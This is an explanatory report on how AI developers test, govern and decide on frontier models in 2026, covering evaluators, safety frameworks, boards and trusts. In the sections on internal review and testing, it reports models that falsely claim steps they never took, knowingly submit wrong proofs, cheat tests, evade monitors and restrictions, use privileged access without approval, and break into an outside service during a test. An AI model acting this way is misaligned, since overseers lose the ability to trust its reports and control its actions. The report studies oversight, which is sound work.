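OpenAI has also given officials early notice of GPT-5.6, as it did with Astra. Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, relaying a report in The Information, describes about a month of work with government agencies to preview the model before its release. Sam Altman was in Washington for part of that work in early June. OpenAI then planned to offer the model to a small group of partners, with the government approving each customer.

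Kokotajlo predicted that companies would confide in the White House, and he gave a cynical reason. A whistleblower might alarm an uninformed president into shutting the project down, but a president who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The Mythos Preview briefings fit his prediction better than the motive he gave, because Anthropic was telling officials about a danger its model posed and published much of the same information within weeks.

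Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through a programme called Glasswing. Members included Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic funded $100 million in credits for them and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. The members were to find and repair flaws in code they controlled before Mythos, or a similar model, became widely available. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported the plan the day after Anthropic published the model's capabilities, so by then the members' advantage was that they could use the model. Google builds rival models, so its membership suggests that Anthropic was willing to let a competitor examine what Mythos could do as long as the weights and methods stayed secret.

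### Wide access inside the company

In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic says it came to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. Staff used it for research and development, training other models, security, and building safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic also reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff from using it.

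None of these statements gives the number of employees with access. "Widespread" could mean most of the company or a few hundred engineers, and an average gain doesn't show how many people it covers. OpenAI's descriptions can be just as vague. Charnock and colleagues quote its statement that "the research team" used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions, but the statement doesn't give the team's size.

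A company can let many employees use a model while restricting knowledge of how it was trained, because engineers don't need to know how another team trained a model in order to use it. Companies also have a reason to widen access once a model works, since a coding model is most useful to them when all their programmers have it. A company that confines a useful model to a few dozen people gives up much of that benefit, though the reason to widen access would weaken if AI systems took over the programmers' work.

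## Who tests the model, and how many people judge the results?

At Anthropic, a new model's test results pass through a short chain of reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how this worked for the model before Mythos Preview. The Takeoff Intel team tested for specific capabilities, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised its findings, and the results went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In Mowshowitz's own interpretation, the chief executive then "decides whatever he wants". Anthropic has since rewritten its safety framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards, but the Responsible Scaling Officer still made the final judgement on Mythos Preview.

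OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the tests more by subject than by the team that ran them. The tests cover alignment and the three areas of the company's safety framework, which are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's own security experts supervised the hardest hacking tests but were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research.

No headcount is available for the evaluators at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. There is also no account of Google DeepMind's chain of review comparable to those for the other two companies. Only partial figures are public. Anthropic had two specialists probe Mythos Preview's knowledge of chemical weapons and surveyed 18 people about its skill at AI research. Its alignment assessment took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". If that means 600 hours, five people working full time could have done it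 in three weeks. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts when it set the pass marks for its newest biology tests.

In his essay for AI Futures, Kokotajlo predicted that only "a few dozen people" would be responsible for making the first AGI trustworthy and checking whether it was. His examples were OpenAI's Preparedness team and its Superalignment team, which no longer exists. He also expected a similarly tiny group of executives and government officials to read the reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

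The limited evidence is consistent with a few dozen specialists testing each model, but can't confirm it. Kokotajlo's second group, the people who judge the results, is easier to recognise today, because a single officer ultimately made one of the most important judgements about Mythos Preview.

Evaluators can delay a model's internal use, but they do not seem to have a veto. Anthropic's testers kept Mythos Preview out of the company's coding tools for 24 hours, and research leadership then decided to let it in. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI does not say in its account of internal deployment who decides whether a model has passed.

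### Why a test before release can come too late

Companies in many industries test a product before they sell it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, cites crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. Such tests make sense when the main danger is to the customer. The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the same approach, and METR admits that its own earlier work did too.

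METR argues that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. A thief could take the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue its own aims, for instance by sabotaging research. All of these dangers begin before a test done just ahead of release. The table applies this argument to tests at two points.

| Harm | When it can begin | Is a test before release in time? | Is a test before internal use in time? |
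|---|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | Release | Yes | Yes |
| Employees misuse the model | Internal use | No | Yes |
| A misaligned model does damage while working for the company | Internal use | No | Yes, if the test reveals the problem |
| A misaligned model does damage during training | Training | No | No |
| Somebody steals the weights | As soon as the weights exist | No | No |

A company can end the danger from selling a model or using it internally by stopping that use, but the risk of theft remains, because a thief can take the weights of a trained model even if nobody ever runs it. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, and to avoid training one they could not secure.

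METR calls tests before release probably necessary but insufficient. At a minimum, it asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants companies to disclose how they make decisions about unreleased models. METR accepts that openness can conflict with security, and that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection.

The events of 2026 mostly support METR. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the company needed safeguards before the test began. Mythos Preview also behaved worst during internal use, before any release. But a test before wide internal use, which METR had asked for, did not catch that behaviour.

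### What the companies tested before internal use

Anthropic had let staff use new snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that they were ready. It added the 24-hour review for Mythos Preview. One of the checks looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Another repeated the behavioural tests while suppressing the model's awareness that it might be in a test, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic later found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

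The reviewers found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But they also found that the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing. It also invented steps it had not carried out and sometimes submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

A day is too short to find rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability *p* in each output, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* outputs. In later monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of outputs, and that earlier versions were clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing them, testers would need at least 30,000 outputs for the first behaviour and at least 1.5 million for the second. Even Anthropic's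 full alignment assessment, which took much longer than a day, generated only tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts.

This calculation assumes that the behaviour is as common in tests as in real work. Anthropic says it had trouble imitating, in its automated tests, the long working sessions in which the worst incidents occurred. More time would therefore have helped only partly. The company called the review a coarse check but worth having, and said it would repeat it for future models. It also plans to rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot.

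OpenAI added safeguards for Astra after the Hugging Face attack. Besides the blocking evaluations, it began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, including its written reasoning. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules, and said in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. It is unclear how much of that time went to testing.

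In one of its later tests, OpenAI simulated Astra doing more than 54,000 tasks of the kind that employees give to Codex, and another system looked for misaligned behaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI considers the result more informative about use inside the company than about use by customers.

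### What outside testers received

Third-party evaluators tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra before release. The table covers the tests with the most published detail, from the two models' system cards.

| Tester | What it received | Limits on the test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed partners (AI research) | Early snapshot of Mythos Preview | Severe shortage of time for experiments | The model rediscovered 4 of 5 key insights from an unpublished project; Opus 4.6 found 2 |
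| Unnamed partners (hacking) | Early snapshot of Mythos Preview | Cap on the length of its output | It completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over 10 hours, but failed in a simulated industrial system |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Astra | Limited time; some tests unfinished | Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring |
| SecureBio, a non-profit | An ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two versions with safeguards | Safeguard filters switched off for capability tests | Astra achieved SecureBio's highest score so far on a virology test |
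| Irregular, a security company | Astra | No public internet access | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Neither card gives the number of days for any of these tests. The AISI ran out of time before it could test how well monitors would keep up with Astra during long tasks, and it made no claim about whether Astra would in fact evade them. Anthropic says its partners' results are a lower bound on what Mythos Preview can do, because the hacking scores were still rising when the model reached the cap and the research tests allowed few experiments.

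Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its abilities, since safeguards may make it refuse to answer, and a version with safeguards to learn about the product that customers will use. SecureBio could examine both because it received several versions. Results from an early snapshot may not apply to the final model, because training continues after the testers receive it. Anthropic's own biology trials with human participants took so long that it ran them on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated scores to show that the final model was similar.

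METR and the research organisation Epoch AI also tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic says it took their findings into account. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave unpublished versions of their safeguard filters to the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. For a separate report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions. The terms of any access that CAISI or Apollo Research had to these two models are not available.

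The published accounts of the tests that the partners ran on Mythos Preview, and that SecureBio and Irregular ran on Astra, do not say what the testers were free to publish themselves. Readers of a system card therefore see an outsider's findings as the company reports them. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings to match the latest version of that organisation's report. The arrangements for embedded evaluators and METR's 2026 study of several companies go further than these short tests.

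### From test scores to a sentence

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. It first ran automated tests. In one, the model made a language-model training program run about 52 times as fast, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6. Anthropic treats any speedup above four times as equivalent to four to eight hours of work. The model found new ways to cheat in two of the tests, so Anthropic discarded the affected runs and had people check the best ones. It did not use the scores in its decision, because recent models had passed nearly all the tests' thresholds and the tests could no longer rule out the ability to automate AI research.

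Anthropic next combined the results of hundreds of tests into a single index and compared the index's recent growth rate with its earlier one. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the recent period began. A factor of two would match the threshold if AI had caused the speed-up, so the choice of starting date could put the result on either side of the threshold.

Anthropic concluded that human researchers had caused the trend. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances, who said that AI had not helped them much. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details of the research are sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information. Another difficulty is that the trend reflects help from earlier models, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will contribute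 to its successors.

To estimate that contribution, Anthropic started from the average fourfold productivity gain its staff had reported. Staff can have ideas faster than the company's computers can test them, so Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double overall progress, and that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

The calculation depends heavily on one number that Anthropic does not give. If progress grows as productivity raised to a fixed power, *e*, and doubling progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, then 40^*e* = 2 and *e* is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times, well below the twofold threshold. If *e* were 0.5, the same gain would reach it.

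In the survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. One yes out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from under 1% to about 27% of staff, even if the respondents had been chosen at random.

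The deciding factor was the Responsible Scaling Officer's view that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The officer based this view on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic calls it an informed judgement whose basis is hard to show to others. The company published some examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview finished a piece of work and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

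The card's summary says that the model does not cross the threshold, and that Anthropic is less confident of this than for any earlier model. It omits the reasons for the lower confidence, including the trend that could fall on either side of the threshold and the divided answers to the survey. The even shorter overall verdict is that catastrophic risks "remain low", though Anthropic warns a few lines later that it increasingly relies on subjective judgement.

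Judgement can also make a model look more dangerous. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions and a warning threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI also wrote in its summary that Astra can break into "many well-protected systems", but the expert-led tests it describes involved one browser and one operating system. Astra needed 29 hours to break into the browser, and the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still assigned the critical rating, which was the cautious choice.

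*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help people make them, and is now whether it can replace scarce world-class expertise. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the post argues that the new threshold is higher and that the change leaves open whether Opus 4.8 would have met the old one. The Mythos Preview card partly supports both views. In it, Anthropic conceded that many models already gave "significant help" on a literal reading of the old wording, but said it had meant something more demanding.

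Later assessments can rely on earlier ones. In a summary published in July, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Any mistake about Fable 5 could therefore carry over to the assessment of Opus 5.

Some errors arise only when results are written up. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 described the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body, and the company corrected the summary 16 days after publication. Its risk update for Mythos Preview at first implied that testers had attacked the whole monitoring system. Three days later Anthropic clarified that they had attacked one key component. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short page about Astra, reports the drop in misaligned behaviour in the simulated coding tasks. It omits the caveat, included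 in the same paragraph of the full card, that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

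## Who decides what happens to a new model?

At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the company's own executives decide whether to use or release a new model. At some of these companies, a board or another body can overrule them, but no such body is publicly known to have stopped a model that way. How effective this power is depends largely on when that body learns of a model and who chose its members.

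### Anthropic's safety framework

An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and letting staff report breaches anonymously. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before releasing the model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, is one of the company's seven co-founders.

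Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February, the day wide internal use of Mythos Preview began. In this version, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. It now publishes roadmaps that set safety goals, and Risk Reports that assess the danger from all its deployed models.

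According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, these reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond that of other companies' existing models. If a rival already sells a model that helps attackers nearly as much as Anthropic's would, Anthropic's model could be dangerous in absolute terms and still add little danger. If Anthropic goes ahead partly on that argument, both the board and the trust must approve.

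This gives the trust something close to a veto, but only in those cases. Executives who conclude that the overall risk is low, as Anthropic's did for Mythos Preview, don't need the marginal argument, so this rule doesn't require them to get the trust's approval.

The trust gained other powers on 29 April, three weeks after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also made regular briefings to the trust a formal requirement.

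Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the company reviews unreleased models before deploying them internally. Anthropic argues there that the kinds of misalignment it considers most manageable are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of a model than through customers' use. If that is right, a rule that covered only releases would miss the larger part of this danger.

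### What the share prospectus reveals

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's unusual share classes, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds details about the employees' class.

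| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters, however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
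| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four founders can therefore decide any general shareholder vote. If no majority of founders agrees, the share's voting power is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days.

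The seven founders control far more of Anthropic than they own. Together they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 10% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares make up about 5%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would not reduce their control of the Class F share. According to the prospectus, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

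The founders cannot use their 50.1% to choose the majority of the board, because the trust holds that power. Anthropic has announced, for example, that the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The trust also advises the board and leadership, but Anthropic does not have to follow that advice.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit notes that the trust's authority works through the board's membership. To remove him, the trust would have to persuade the directors to do so or replace them with others who would, which makes its most important power slow to use.

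In October, the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so neither was a trustee when Anthropic decided what to do with Mythos Preview in April.

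Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' biographies partly support him. The four trustees have plenty of experience in running institutions and in national security, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. A trustee who isn't a specialist can still ask why a model is already in use, but will depend more on the company's explanation.

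Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, points out that this exempts Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, chairs the board and sits on the nominating committee. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up a separate safety and risk committee. The lead independent director is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

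### OpenAI's committees and the attorneys general

OpenAI's safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

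If a model has "high" capability in one of the fields that the framework covers, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If the capability is "critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Astra was rated critical in hacking, so OpenAI needed safeguards while training it as well as before selling it. A spokesperson told Mills in November 2026 that OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

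OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles Anthropic's use of marginal risk. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, but it does not need an outside trust's approval.

OpenAI also accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, when they reviewed its restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

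Under the conditions, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can order safeguards for OpenAI's models, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

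These conditions make it hard for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly, which is an advantage over a policy that a company can rewrite on its own. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and one of them is Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions they may have to reverse. The committee's power to stop a release is also clearer than its power to order employees to stop using a model internally.

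### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under its September 2025 framework, it writes a safety case for a model that has reached such a level, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. DeepMind also requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that have reached certain levels in AI research.

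An earlier version of the framework named three councils within DeepMind and Google that might approve the response to a dangerous capability, but did not say who sat on them. If a model poses a serious danger to the public that Google has not mitigated, the company aims to share information with governments, which is weaker than a duty to tell them.

Meta's February 2025 framework is stricter in one respect, because the company says it will stop development if the remaining risk is critical. If the risk is high, it will not release the model and will limit access to a small research group. Senior leaders decide after research teams and other reviewers assess the model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders could not force him to accept a different decision.

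Elon Musk's xAI assigns particular staff to manage particular risks under its August 2025 framework. The framework describes no board committee comparable to OpenAI's. The table compares the five arrangements, using the most recent rules described above.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who must hear of it | Internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialist teams | Responsible Scaling Officer on risk; chief executive on use | Board; also the trust if marginal risk is part of the case | Board and trust | Yes, through a review before deployment |
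| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board and its safety committee | Safety committee | Partly; critical models need safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance body | No separate body named | Governments, as an aim, in serious cases | Large-scale use of some models for AI research |
| Meta | Research teams and other reviewers | Senior leaders | No separate body named | No outside body named | Yes; restricted access, or an end to development |
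| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Management | No separate body named | Law enforcement, if a grave threat is imminent | Less clearly than at Anthropic |

### Who made the decisions of 2026?

Anthropic's research leadership approved Mythos Preview for internal use after the 24-hour review. Anthropic later decided to withhold the model from general sale, mainly on evidence of its skill at hacking, but its published account does not name the people who made that decision. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. The company's best-known act of restraint was therefore voluntary, and the executives who chose it could have decided otherwise without breaking the policy.

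Outsiders could use the system card and the redacted risk report to judge whether Anthropic's reasons for this decision were plausible, but they could not tell who had argued for or against release.

OpenAI's decision about its long-horizon model, which could work on its own for long periods, was about internal use from the start. After the model posted its test results on GitHub, OpenAI withdrew it and recorded further examples of misbehaviour. Researchers then worked on ways to control it. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had improved its safeguards and redeployed the model. Transformer notes that no law had required OpenAI to withdraw it.

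An OpenAI employee known as Roon called the decision a good sign for safety, because OpenAI took a "well loved system" offline even though this somewhat disrupted its internal work. This suggests that concerned staff or managers prevailed over people who wanted to keep using the model. But the public did not learn of the incident for at least ten weeks, so nobody outside the company could press OpenAI to withdraw the model sooner or question its return.

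In August, OpenAI paused some of its training while it was responding to the Hugging Face attack and warning about Astra's hacking skills. On 18 August, it disclosed that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It started that run on 28 August and described the new safeguards in *Path to Astra* four days later.

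Under the Preparedness Framework, the final decision to resume belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. OpenAI announced both the pause and the restart as company decisions. Outsiders heard about the restart afterward, so they could not comment beforehand on whether the safeguards were ready. Still, they heard sooner than they had about the long-horizon model, and they knew the pause was linked to specific dangers.

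In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model sometimes did things it did not have permission to do in internal tests. The public learned of this from the press on 28 September. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but does not by itself determine whether employees may keep using it.

Anthropic made a broader decision in the autumn. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Dario Amodei had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which he said would help safety and security measures keep up with development. The company was willing to announce a delay to new products eleven days after its shares began trading publicly.

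About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That article is an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report and is weak evidence on its own. The activation may not have caused the later pause.

A pause in general release also leaves open whether and how a company uses its models internally. Six days before the announcement, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. If a company stops releasing models but keeps developing and using them, the gap between what it has and what the public knows could grow.

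### How many people could stop a model?

About 11 people held some formal power to stop a model at Anthropic: about six directors in mid-2026, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei; the four trustees in office in October; and the Responsible Scaling Officer, assuming that officer is not a director. The chief executive can stop a model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer can at least prevent a favourable judgement about its risks. The trustees could use their power only when the company's case depended partly on marginal risk.

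OpenAI's foundation had about eight directors in late 2025, including Altman, and four of them sat on the Safety and Security Committee. Together, the two companies gave roughly 19 people some formal power to stop a model. A comparable count for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would require knowing who sits on their internal decision bodies.

Power is less widely spread than even the figure of 19 suggests, because a chief executive can stop a model alone, while directors who want to stop one against his wishes need a majority. At Anthropic, four of the six directors would have to agree. At OpenAI, three of the four members of the safety committee would have to agree, if it decides by simple majority. They would also have to know about the model in time to call a vote.

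Many more people can influence the decision. Evaluators can report a danger that executives would find hard to ignore, and government officials can threaten new rules. But the US government had a say over the first customers for GPT-5.6 only because OpenAI agreed to it. Cloud providers and investors can also make demands, although the shares Anthropic issues to partners such as Amazon and Google carry almost no votes.

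Employees may have the most influence, because a company cannot easily replace its researchers. OpenAI's employees have already used this influence to reverse a board decision. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, as it had the right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

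That revolt shows that a formal majority can fail if the people who build the models refuse to accept its decision. But it was about who should run the company, so it doesn't show that staff would defend an unsafe model. Employees can also push toward caution. According to Mills, some at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the companies should train new models at all, and some fear that executives will put profit before safety. These employees have no vote on a release, and executives can go ahead despite their objections.

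### Are the boards and the trust real checks?

The best evidence that the overseers are independent comes from their powers over appointments. Anthropic's founders cannot choose most of the directors, and the trustees have no financial stake that would lose value if the company delayed a product. Public shareholders cannot force a release by voting the board out. The Standard describes this as insulation from investor pressure. At OpenAI, the attorneys general made some of the safety committee's powers conditions that the company cannot drop at will.

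The two companies also made costly decisions to hold models back in 2026. A defender of their governance could argue that executives act more carefully because they know a board may question them later, so a strong board would seldom have to overrule anyone. But a board could also seldom overrule executives because it is passive or uninformed. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could delay a release until OpenAI met its demands, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. Outsiders therefore can't tell these explanations apart.

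Critics can point to how easily companies change their own rules. Anthropic had four versions of its policy in force between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had to consult the trust before approving them. The chief executive therefore could not rewrite the policy alone, but the consultation requirement did not give the trust a veto.

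In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand, eight days before it activated that level for Claude Opus 4. It called the change minor. Earlier, the company had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It later extended the limit to six months, explaining that rushed tests were of lower quality.

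Another change clarified the threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 originally could have meant either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning on 2 April 2026, five days before publishing the Mythos Preview system card. Mythos Preview might well have crossed the threshold under the second meaning, since staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain.

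Anthropic said it was responding to readers and had always meant the first reading. That reading is also a more direct measure of the danger, and staff estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. The change therefore does not prove that Anthropic reworded the definition to obtain a convenient result. But it shows how much can depend on a definition, and the executives who propose one also know how their newest model is performing.

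The prospectus gives executives a commercial reason to interpret such rules generously. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's plan depends on AI systems that improve their successors, and the company claims that it will lose to rivals without them. He also concluded that, apart from letting in embedded evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The November pause partly contradicts him, because Anthropic delayed its own releases, but it does not show whether the company would slow the internal work its plan depends on.

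The critics are right that in most cases neither company's governance forces its executives to be cautious, but a determined majority of a board or the trust could still change a company's leadership and, over time, its policies. They have much less control over what happens to a particular model. The trust might need weeks to replace directors and persuade the board to act, while Mythos Preview went from a small testing group to wide internal use in a day.

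## When have overseers not been told?

In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, but some of its former members say he kept important information from them.

### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board learned of the launch on Twitter. According to Fortune (2024), she also accused Sam Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases lying outright.

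Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the November 2023 crisis, gave OpenAI's side in The Economist. They wrote that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project and built it on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. On that account, the directors were not informed of a product decision, rather than a new capability. Management may not have told them because few people at OpenAI expected much of ChatGPT. Yet it reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, so a board that is told only what executives consider important can miss the most important decision.

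Toner's more serious charge was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. In the best-supported example of a lapse in those processes, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this in June 2024, then checked its records and confirmed it. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that an employee told OpenAI's independent directors about the missed approval in a hallway, just after they left a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned it.

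Some of the former insiders later testified under oath in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued them, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. On 7 May the jury watched a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that the board's concerns about Altman included lies and resistance to oversight, and that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. In testimony played on 6 May, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

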